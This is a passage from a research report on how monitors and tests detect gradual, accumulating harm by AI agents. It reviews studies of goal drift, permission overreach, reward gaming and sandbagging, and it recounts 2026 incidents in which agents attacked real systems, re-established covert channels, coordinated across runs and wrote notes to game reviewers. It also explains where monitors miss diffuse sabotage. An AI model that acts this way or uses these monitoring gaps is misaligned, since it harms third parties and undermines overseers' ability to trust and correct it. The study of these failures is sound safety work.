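Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting failure is far easier than locating it, citing an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88% on terminal runs. But three quarters of those runs contained a mistake, so a model that flagged every run without reading it would have scored 86%.

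These results are much weaker than the examples in earlier sections assumed. If the scores behind GPT-5.5's verdicts are normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and flawed runs, a mistake in a software-engineering run raises the score by only about 0.8 standard deviations. At a threshold that flags 1% of sound runs, GPT-5.5 would catch about 6% of the flawed software-engineering runs and about 39% of the flawed short biology runs.

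Canale and Soulis got better results with newer models that watched runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the model could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of 62 runs that were going to fail and in 2 of 25 that were going to succeed. Its interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by about 46 percentage points, so many interventions did not fix the problem.

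A model could explain failures well without being good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it diagnosed finished runs but 31 when it monitored runs live. It often intervened early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward.

The low false alarm rate calls for caution. Two false alarms in only 25 successful runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. The shop's written rules and exact right answers also gave the monitor more to check against than a software project would, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably.

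### Reading whole, in pieces or in summary

How a model reads the transcript affects what it can find. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the longer Who&When logs in several ways:

| How GPT-4o read the log | Right agent | Right step | Within five steps | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 57% | 4% | 43% | 17,000 |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 36% | 8% | 34% | 88,000 |
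| By repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 44% | 7% | 36% | 35,000 |
| All at once to choose the agent, then through that agent's steps | 57% | 12% | Not reported | 149,000 |

The absolute scores are out of date, but the differences between the methods make sense. Reading everything at once gives the model the context it needs to judge who went wrong, while reading step by step makes it examine each action more closely. Stopping at the first apparent mistake becomes risky in long runs, because the model may wrongly object to a sound step before it reaches the real mistake.

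The whole transcript may not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The longest run in *TRAIL* was 7.5 million tokens, more than seven times GPT-4.1's limit. A transcript that fits can still be difficult to check, because of its length and three other factors that *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) identifies: how much evidence the answer requires, how widely that evidence is scattered, and how many dependent steps of reasoning connect it to the answer. Finding the billing agent's rounding error requires only three pieces of evidence and little reasoning, but the pieces are spread over 243 steps.

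A long transcript is easier to read in pieces, but a piece may look fine when read without the others. In *iOSWorld* (2026), two AI judges graded 128 runs by phone agents against a list of criteria, and people graded the same runs. The judge that read each run as a whole wrongly passed 79 criteria, while the one that judged step by step wrongly passed 188.

A monitor could search for the relevant pieces instead, but it would need to know what to search for. *HMARS* (2026) used questions whose answers depended on 8.6 distant passages on average, and a standard similarity search found about a third of those passages. That result is not typical, because the test includes only questions chosen because such a search does badly on them. But the billing run is also hard to search this way, since a specification about cents and a test tolerance may share few words.

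AI judges with tools can keep searching and follow up on what they find, as *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes for long logs. When they stop searching affects their results. In *CodeTracer* (2026), models looked for every step that contributed to a failure. GPT-5 stopped early, and 45% of the steps it named were right. Claude Sonnet 4 used almost twice as many tokens and found 55% of the relevant steps, but only 41% of the steps it named were right.

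Another approach is to score the steps separately and then connect them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier text, to measure how much each later step drew on each earlier one. They then add part of each later step's suspicion score to the earlier steps it drew on. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this method found the exact faulty step in 34% of the hand-crafted Who&When runs, compared with 22% for the best prompting method.

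Summaries let a model cover a run of any length, but they can leave out important details. *TraceSIR* (2026) condenses long transcripts before analysing them and acknowledges that the result depends on the model that condenses them. In the $2 million theft, a summary of step 330 might read "configured test payments" and omit the account number. Instructions to look for particular dangers can also cause important details to be lost, and probably did when Anthropic's second-stage filter dropped the two mass deletions.

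If overseers know in advance what to count, a running tally works much better than asking a model to work out totals from the full transcript. *Oolong* (2025) found that models have more trouble combining many small facts as a text gets longer, even when each fact is easy to judge by itself. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports scores between 29% and 43% when models had to work out totals from the full records. A Qwen model that received a tally of fixed size scored 89%, close to the 93% it reached with exact totals. A running record of an agent's new permissions and weakened checks would be such a tally.

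### How people compare

People label the transcripts in nearly all of these tests, so a model would lose points for finding a fault they had missed. The tests therefore cannot show that a model finds faults better than people do, but they can show how often people agree with each other.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a phone agent had succeeded. Finding the first mistake is harder, but Rahman and colleagues' annotators still reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people agreed 86.8% of the time on which types of error a run contained, and an AI model agreed with them 88.0% of the time. Many of those agreements were that an error was absent, and kappa was only 0.47 between the two people and 0.54 between the model and the people.

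People take a long time to review transcripts. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each run in *TRAIL*. The Who&When experts spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), who looked for fabricated information in industrial workflows, took 8 to 12 minutes per run. At the pace of the *TRAIL* annotators, reviewing the billing engineer's 20 runs a week would take 10 to 13 hours.

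To save time, people can check only what a model flags. *Counsel* (2026) did this and acknowledges that it favours precision over recall. The method shows how often the model's flags are correct but not how many faults the model misses.

### One glaring error or many slight ones

Today's models are best suited to catching a single obvious error, such as a payment to an account that appears nowhere in the task. A monitor that reads the run so far and the pending payment can block the payment without working out where the error began. The main drawback is false alarms. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's false-alarm rate of 8%, 10,000 error-free runs a week would produce 800 false alarms.

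The tests provide much less evidence about how well models find many slight errors, because most tests assign each failure to one step. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, tell the model to blame a repeated bad strategy on the step that introduced it. Rahman and colleagues exclude failures without a single turning point from their analysis of first mistakes, although such failures make up about 43% of the failed runs they collected.

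A method that often misjudges single runs can still find patterns across many runs. All the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried usually named the wrong step, yet each correctly identified which agent in a team caused the most failures overall. But detecting a change in an agent's performance can take many runs. Suppose an agent starts to underperform, and the share of its software runs that contain a mistake rises from 30% to 40%. A reader that made no errors would need about 350 runs from before the change and 350 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. GPT-5.5, with the error rates in the table, would need about 4,800 runs from each period, because the share of runs it flags would rise by less than three percentage points.

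A change in the kind of work could easily hide such a small rise or be mistaken for one. GPT-5.5 flagged 11% of sound biology runs and about 80% of sound terminal runs. This gap reflects the uncertainty in the honest baseline from the earlier calculations, and here it is far larger than the rise overseers would be looking for.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

An agent that makes an honest mistake usually does nothing to hide it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, though usually no agent acted on it. An agent that intended harm might avoid leaving such evidence, or explain it away. It could also complete its main task correctly, leaving no failure to investigate. Results on honest mistakes may therefore overestimate how well AI models find sabotage.

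Some deliberate harm would be easier to recognise than a coding mistake because it has no plausible innocent purpose. But a monitor has to look for harm as well as poor work. Rahman and colleagues had an AI judge look for unsafe actions, and it found 65, mostly overwritten files and deleted data. Of these actions, 54% counted as correct steps under the labels for task errors.

Even a monitor that recognised every failure would flag most honest runs on the long research tasks at which OpenAI's agents usually fail.

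## Do agents' real failures come in one step or build up?

Agents fail in both ways. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, a little over half of the failures had a decisive first mistake, and the rest built up without a turning point. These were unintentional mistakes on ordinary tasks. Other researchers have studied gradual change more directly by giving an agent a goal, pressuring it to abandon that goal, and measuring how far it departs from the goal over many steps.

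### Drift away from a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage the shares of a fictional investment firm. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model then received emails and news articles favouring the other goal. The drift score measures how much these messages reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If that share is 80% without the messages and 60% with them, the score is 0.2.

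When the instructions only stated the goal, agents meant to maximise profits finished with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those meant to minimise emissions between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents to ignore every other consideration greatly reduced the drift in all four models.

In a second experiment, the agents first had to pursue profit as a temporary means and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares, even after 64. Much of the drift was agents failing to sell shares that no longer fitted the goal. This is hard to catch with a monitor that scores actions, because the harm comes from inaction.

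To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone does not explain it. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of behaviour in their own record, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

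Newer models resist the pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when models took over runs in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal over the next ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in that time.

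When the inherited run included a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully. Most of the other models recognised the right goal and invested new money to match it, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. A reviewer who checked only their new purchases would have found nothing wrong, even though the portfolio as a whole still served the wrong goal.

Coding agents can drift too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row. In one setting, the instructions put speed ahead of repeated security checks, while the code contained comments in favour of the checks. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction in all ten runs at the start but broke it in all ten by step 9. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Many people would welcome GPT-5 mini's drift towards more security,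 but a company that tested only the first task would have wrongly concluded that the agent followed its instructions.

Averaging over ten runs can also make abrupt changes look gradual. In each task, the agent either followed the instruction or didn't, so a violation rate that climbs smoothly from 0% to 100% could come from ten agents that each switched suddenly at different times. An overseer would then have to look for a single change in each run, which is the problem CUSUM solves.

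Some failures in very long runs seem abrupt. In *Vending-Bench*, agents run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context window was.

### One bad step makes the next more likely

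Even a very short record of bad behaviour can influence a model. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios. Each scenario included three harmful earlier actions and a choice between two safe and two unsafe next actions. In one, a student has already paid for leaked exam questions and must decide whether to keep using them.

Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe action, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of the scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. When Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, the first four models chose unsafe actions in 91% to 98% of the scenarios. Two smaller models that had also started at 0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rose only to 14% and 22%.

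The added sentence had little effect by itself. After three safe actions, every model's unsafe rate was 8% or below with the sentence included. Models differed in how many earlier harmful actions it took to change their behaviour. With the sentence included, one harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's unsafe rate from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3% or below after one harmful action and rose to 76% after two.

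For the strongest models, a bad history was harmful only when combined with a reason to continue it. Ordinary instructions may contain milder reasons, such as a request to follow a program's existing conventions. But Rodríguez Salgado wrote the histories by hand, switched off the models' reasoning where possible, and gave them only one choice per scenario. The exact rates are also uncertain, because Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions 91% of the time in the main experiment but only about 70% of the time in a second experiment that also used three harmful actions.

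Real runs show a similar dependence between steps. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If each step depended only on the one before, a 400-step software run would contain about 19 wrong steps in about 11 clusters. The same number of independent errors would form about 18 clusters. Clustering helps monitors that average their scores over a window of consecutive steps.

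Some of the clustering may arise because some tasks are harder than others. But AI judges that classified the mistakes found that later mistakes were more often consequences of earlier ones. The share of mistakes that didn't result from earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

Feedback from the environment strongly affects whether agents recover. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes many failures on graphical interfaces as long stretches in which the agent keeps acting without making progress. Such repetition is easy to detect, even if no single click looks suspicious.

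The end of a run often doesn't show what went wrong. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports worse results for agents making production decisions. Their first errors came early, their accuracy never recovered, and no intermediate step looked unusual by itself. Rahman and colleagues' agents did better, since the step after an error was correct about 60% of the time in software runs.

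### Which kinds of failure are most common

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour. They built 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools and had GPT-5.4 play a user who pressured the agent for up to four turns. An AI judge found unsafe behaviour in 47.1% of runs on average, but the rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B.

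Agents failed most often by acting on misleading context (77.9%), compounding errors over several steps (71.5%) and drifting from the objective (67.7%). They did better when the limit was explicit, for example when someone interrupted them or an action required permissions they didn't have. Jia and colleagues conclude that agents are worse at staying on course during a task than at respecting clear boundaries.

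Four turns is very short for a test of gradual failure, however. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns, using five models:

| Kind of failure | Unsafe runs, up to 4 turns | Unsafe runs, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| The other 14 kinds | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All | 43.3% | 49.4% |

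Unsafe runs involving long-horizon instability rose from 22 to 28 out of 35, but with so few runs the size of the increase is uncertain. Objective drift did not increase, which suggests that agents that drifted usually did so early. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs in detail and found that in 54.7% of them the agent first acted unsafely within two turns.

In one example, an agent handling a building permit checked the inspection records, which showed that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending. At the next turn, it wrote that it had found no discrepancy, and it then finalised the permit. The harm came in the last step, but a reviewer would have to compare that step with the first one to see that it was wrong.

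Small differences between the categories mean little because the judgements are uncertain. When pairs of people labelled 160 of the runs, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and their individual labels matched GPT-5.4's 78.1% of the time.

### Random error and steady bias

Whether small errors build up depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose the error at each step is a constant b plus a random part with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As with suspicion scores, the constant parts add up to nb over n independent steps, while the random parts partly cancel and typically reach only about σ√n.

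If the billing program rounds to the nearest cent, each invoice is off by up to half a cent in either direction. Over ten million invoices, these errors typically add up to about $9. If the program always drops the fraction instead, the company loses half a cent per invoice on average, or about $50,000 in total.

Errors can cancel only if some of them are in the company's favour. An agent that sometimes deletes useful files doesn't create equally useful ones at other times to make up for it. If every error does some harm, the total grows with n, and the agent's randomness affects only the timing of the harm. Clustering also makes totals less predictable. Given the dependence between steps in Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the number of wrong steps would vary about 1.5 times as much from run to run as it would if errors were independent.

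Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random. They generally had each model attempt the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. For programming tasks, a result was the list of tests that the model's code passed. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

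Variance accounted for a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in attempts with more actions than the median, although longer and shorter attempts had similar average scores. Larger, more capable Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy.

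Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable reading of their results for single tasks with known right answers. It is less reassuring about diffuse threats, because a bias that hardly matters in one task can dominate the total over many. For n independent tasks, the share of the squared total error due to variance is

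σ² / (σ² + nb²)

If the bias b is a tenth of the standard deviation σ, variance makes up 99% of the squared error in a single task. Its share of the cumulative squared error falls to 50% over 100 tasks and to 1% over 10,000. An agent could therefore look erratic in every individual test even if a steady bias causes nearly all of its cumulative damage.

Averaging several attempts has the same effect. When Hägele and colleagues combined answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They believe their tasks rewarded essentially the right behaviour, but they expect that if training rewarded the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models become more capable.

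There is good evidence that agents have a steady bias towards overstepping their permissions. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that agents could complete within their permissions but that also offered a tempting shortcut outside them. For example, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. The most capable models took the shortcuts in 43% to 61% of runs, without being told to. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the violations were mostly avoidable.

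Cao and colleagues ran every task four times and argue that the violations were persistent. Their task-by-task results support this much more strongly than the stability of each model's overall rate, which varied by less than two percentage points between repeats. The total from 648 coin flips would be almost as stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of runs. If every task had carried that same risk, about 97% of tasks would have had at least one violation in four attempts, but only 66% did. On those tasks, the model overstepped 86% of the time. Whether it overstepped therefore depended much more on the task than on chance, and resampling would make most of these violations look like normal behaviour.

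Unnecessary access to data usually came in the early or middle part of a run, while agents tended to expand the task itself in the second half. An overseer who checked only the beginning would miss many of the later violations. Each violation was still a recognisable action, because Cao and colleagues identified violations by comparing the agent's actions with a prepared list. They note that this method misses kinds of overreach they had not anticipated.

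### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incidents of 2026 ended in conspicuous acts, but some developed over time. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents had been communicating through a channel nobody had intended for that use. OpenAI cleared the channel without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Some of them justified continuing the attack by pointing out that others were already taking part.

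The attack on another company was plainly wrong, but the first messages between agents might have looked like clutter. Overseers had an early chance to discover the problem, but OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. Anderson does not say when each stage happened, so his account does not show how long the agents went undetected.

Anthropic found the three break-ins by its Claude models only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records, and it reported them on July 30. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. Its August 31 statement doesn't give the length of the runs or how long the break-ins went unnoticed.

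In these three cases, the steps were wrong mainly because the models took them against real systems. The models were doing what a cybersecurity test requires, and the testers had told them they had no internet access. Continuing became harder to excuse as evidence accumulated that the systems were real. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the models may have interpreted this evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. A monitor that read one step, with no information about whether the target was real, could not have distinguished a permitted attack from a break-in.

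The UK's AI Security Institute found the fourth incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, in its own testing and reported it on August 4. According to Anderson, copies of the model coordinated across separate test runs. Anyone reviewing the runs one at a time would have seen only part of what happened. Neither Anderson nor Anthropic says how long the activity lasted before the testers noticed it.

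Anthropic has also described catching a gradual change while training a model. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. No single note did any harm, but the notes were odd enough to attract attention. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return the model to a point before it had learned this behaviour. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to cheat for rewards until late in training.

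Gradual changes in training may also contribute to sudden incidents later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The company suspects that similar flaws in its real training contributed to the summer's incidents but does not consider them the only cause.

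### Which failures people find

The break-ins all crossed a clear boundary and affected someone else's systems. An agent that does its work slightly badly leaves no such evidence, so we should expect public records to contain mostly conspicuous failures, whichever kind is actually more common.

Suppose that agents cause ten break-ins and ten cases of lasting, deliberate underperformance, and that overseers have a 50% chance of discovering each break-in but only a 1% chance of discovering each case of underperformance. On average, the record will show five break-ins, but there is a 90% chance that it will show no underperformance. A record without diffuse incidents of this kind is therefore almost as likely when ten have happened as when none have. Even with 100 cases, the chance that overseers discover none is 37%.

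One recorded exception is a hacking group's use of Claude for espionage, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It involved tasks that looked harmless one at a time. But people directed that campaign, and its purpose was clearly harmful once investigators saw the tasks together. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would notice an agent that chose to underperform steadily.

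Conspicuous acts can also go unnoticed if nobody reads the run's log. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of which were irreversible. Some of the 65 occurred in runs that had passed their final test. In one such run, the agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

Experiments have the opposite bias, because researchers design them to produce the failures they want to study. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took an unauthorised shortcut, and they warn that their rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The experiments show that steady bias and gradual drift can happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

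After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests for escapes and faulty isolation. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but no further break-ins. The search was well suited to finding similar incidents, but it could not have found a model that stayed inside its test environment and did slightly worse research than it could.

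## How should a test of accumulating harm be scored?

For a concentrated threat, "caught or not" is a good score. Suppose testers have the billing agent try to send $2 million to the wrong account in each of 100 runs, and a check blocks 90 of the payments. The company then knows that each attempt has about a 10% chance of success and an expected cost of $200,000. It doesn't matter when the alarm comes, as long as it comes before the money leaves.

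With a diffuse threat, the timing of the alarm matters a lot. If the agent loses $400 at every step, an alarm at step 10 limits the loss to $4,000, while an alarm at step 399 lets it reach $159,600. A score that only counts whether the threat was caught gives both alarms the same credit.

### Two checks that change places

Four other measures give a fuller picture:

- Total harm before detection is the sum of hₜ over all steps until someone stops the agent. If nobody does, it is the harm of the whole run.
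- Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the harmful behaviour and the alarm.
- Harm per unit of useful work is the total harm divided by the honest work that gets done, such as the number of finished jobs. Without this measure, a check that stopped every run at step 10 would look excellent.
- False alarms per run, at a stated audit budget, show whether anyone will have time to read the alarms.

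Suppose a company has 1,000 honest runs and one harmful run in a week. The harmful run loses $400 at each of its 400 steps. Check A catches 95% of such harmful runs, always after 300 steps. Check B catches 80%, always after 50 steps, but flags ten times as many honest runs as Check A.

| Measure | Check A | Check B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 95% | 80% | A |
| Detection delay | 300 steps | 50 steps | B |
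| Average loss per harmful run, if every alarm stops the run | $122,000 | $48,000 | B |
| Harmful runs that lose more than $100,000 | 100% | 20% | B |
| Honest runs flagged | 1% | 10% | A |
| Loss per finished honest job, if every alarm stops the run | $123 | $53 | B |
| Average loss per harmful run, if an engineer must confirm each alarm and can read 20 a week | $122,000 | $138,000 | A |

Check A has the better catch rate, but its alarm comes when the loss has already reached $120,000, so every harmful run exceeds the company's $100,000 limit. Check B is much better if its alarms stop the agent automatically. If an engineer has to confirm them first, there are about 100 false alarms and only 20 reviews, so a correct alarm has only a 20% chance of being read. Check B might do better with a higher threshold, so testers should set each check's threshold so that its alarms fit the same audit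 budget before comparing losses.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, found a similar gap between detecting a violation and detecting it in time. They tested checks on 216 coding-agent runs, half of which contained a violation such as deleting a database. A check built from 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, and an AI model flagged 95%. But only 23% of the pattern check's detections came within three steps after the violation began, compared with 89% of the AI model's. Random timing would have done about as well as the pattern check, which on average raised its alarm five steps before the violation began.

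This timing score covers only the runs that a check detects, so a check that caught one run in a hundred promptly would get a perfect score. Multiplying it by the catch rate fixes this, and gives 20% for the pattern check and 85% for the AI model. The three-step window is harder to adapt to diffuse threats. Under it, Check B would score zero, although a delay of 50 steps costs the company only $20,000. For accumulating harm, it makes more sense to convert the delay into a loss.

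Testers also have to decide in advance when the harmful behaviour begins. In an example from *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a monitor's score was already above the threshold after the user's request, before the agent had acted. The same evidence appears in runs where the agent later refuses, so an alarm at that point is weak evidence about the agent. But an early alarm can be correct, as it would have been in the $2 million theft at step 130, when the agent obtained permission to start payments, long before any money moved.

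### Per step, per run or per year

A false alarm rate means little unless it is stated per step or per run. A check with a 1% rate per step flags about 98% of honest 400-step runs if its errors are independent, as in the first billing example, while a check with a 1% rate per run flags 1% of them. Real errors tend to cluster, so testers should count flagged runs directly instead of calculating the number from the rate per step.

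The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful runs are. In the larger set of runs that Felicia and colleagues assembled, 8.1% were harmful. They calculate that 60% of the AI model's alarms would be correct at that rate. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 590 of the model's alarms would be correct.

Rates per step can also understate harm. One leak of private data in a 400-step run gives a harmful-step rate of 0.25%, so a company that accepted a rate of 1% could have a leak in every run. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, call this a control-unit mismatch. They replayed logged agent runs with a gate that kept the harmful-step rate within a set limit. At three of the four settings they highlight, harm occurred in 13% to 23% of runs, as often as with no gate.

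Their alternative is a harm ledger, which covers every action the agent takes before the gate stops it. Harm stays on the ledger even if the agent later repairs it. In its main form, the ledger records only whether any harm occurred, so a one-cent overcharge counts as much as a $2 million theft. A ledger for diffuse threats has to add up amounts, and the billing company would also want it to subtract refunds.

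The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting violations both per step and per run, along with the number of steps until the first violation. Even a whole run can be too small a unit when losses add up over many runs. If the company's limit is annual, the test should estimate the annual loss.

### Harm that is hard to see or to measure

Testers can only add up the harm they find. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia and Neekhra, 2026) compared an AI judge that read only the transcript with one that inspected the files and records the agent had changed. In two test environments, the transcript judge found 53% of the confirmed harms, while the two judges together found 94%. In a third, the figures were 67% and 77%. If testers use the same transcript monitor to detect harm and to measure it, the total will omit any harm the monitor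 misses, and the safeguard will look better than it is.

Other harms have no natural unit. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) scores gradual changes to an agent's saved instructions and memory by adding up the edits that loosen its limits, with more weight for edits to more important files. The weights are a judgement, and they can change which agent scores worse. Suppose one agent makes two bad edits to a core file and another makes five to a minor file. The first agent scores worse, by 6 points to 5, if core files count three times as much, but the second scores worse, by 5 to 4, if they count only twice as much.

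Research quality is even harder to score. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a model's best attempts get the lowest mark, the test cannot show whether the model has started to do slightly worse. A practical substitute is to give agents research problems with known solutions and measure how much longer they take than an honest baseline. This measures delay but not the loss from good ideas that an agent never pursues.

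### What a short test can miss

The runs in *StepShield* average 12.7 steps. In the earlier CUSUM example, a diffuse harm that raised each score by 0.25 set off an alarm after 196 steps on average. A 100-step test would usually end before that alarm, so a useful check would appear to fail. It would also end before the work of some agents began to deteriorate, for example after 200 steps, and so make a weak check look adequate.

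Long tasks are expensive to build, and this has limited measurements of ability too. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Understanding AI reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. In August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR added much longer tasks in November.

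Rare failures make the problem worse. METR (2026) estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure the length of task that models complete 99% of the time. The rule of three gives roughly the same number for ruling out a failure rate above 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of them were broken. A test of a safeguard has the same difficulty if a few runs that testers labelled honest actually contain harm.

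### How many independent runs there are

A 400-step run produces 400 suspicion scores but only one total loss. Repeating the same task helps less than it might seem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the randomness between attempts from the differences between tasks. The variance of an average result is

(τ² + v/N) / M

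- τ² is the variance between tasks.
- v is the average variance between attempts at the same task.
- N is the number of attempts at each task.
- M is the number of tasks.

Suppose a check catches 70% of sabotage attempts on average, but its catch rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If testers run 20 tasks once each, their estimate of the average has a standard error of about 10 points. Running each task ten times reduces this only to 7 points, while spreading the same 200 runs over 200 different tasks reduces it to about 3.

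This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of the work the agent will do. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction between performance on the questions in a test and performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population, and a company that wants to know how a check will work next month needs the result for the wider population.

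Differences between checks are often too small to detect with the number of runs performed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran each of several coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing about the agent had changed. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, testers would need to run each agent through all the tasks about nine times to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and about 36 times for a one-point difference.

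If the effect builds up over time, testers have to repeat the whole process from the beginning. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined methods by which agents improve over a series of attempts. Detecting a 3.4-point gap between two methods, the median gap in nine earlier papers, took 5 to 23 independent repeats of each method, depending on the test. Detecting a 1.2-point gap took 33 to 181.

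### One pattern of behaviour

Even a large test may cover only one way for harm to accumulate. Suppose the CUSUM check from the earlier example monitors an agent whose work is slightly bad at every step, costing $200 each time. The average loss before the alarm is about $39,000. If only every second step is bad, the average harm per step halves, but the delay rises from 196 steps to about 800 by the same approximation. About 400 of those steps are bad, so the loss roughly doubles, to $80,000.

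The nuclear accountants' simulations showed the same sensitivity, and no test was best for every pattern of loss. Testers should therefore report results separately for steady harm, short bursts, intermittent harm and harm that starts late. An average over these patterns would depend mostly on how many examples of each the testers happened to include.

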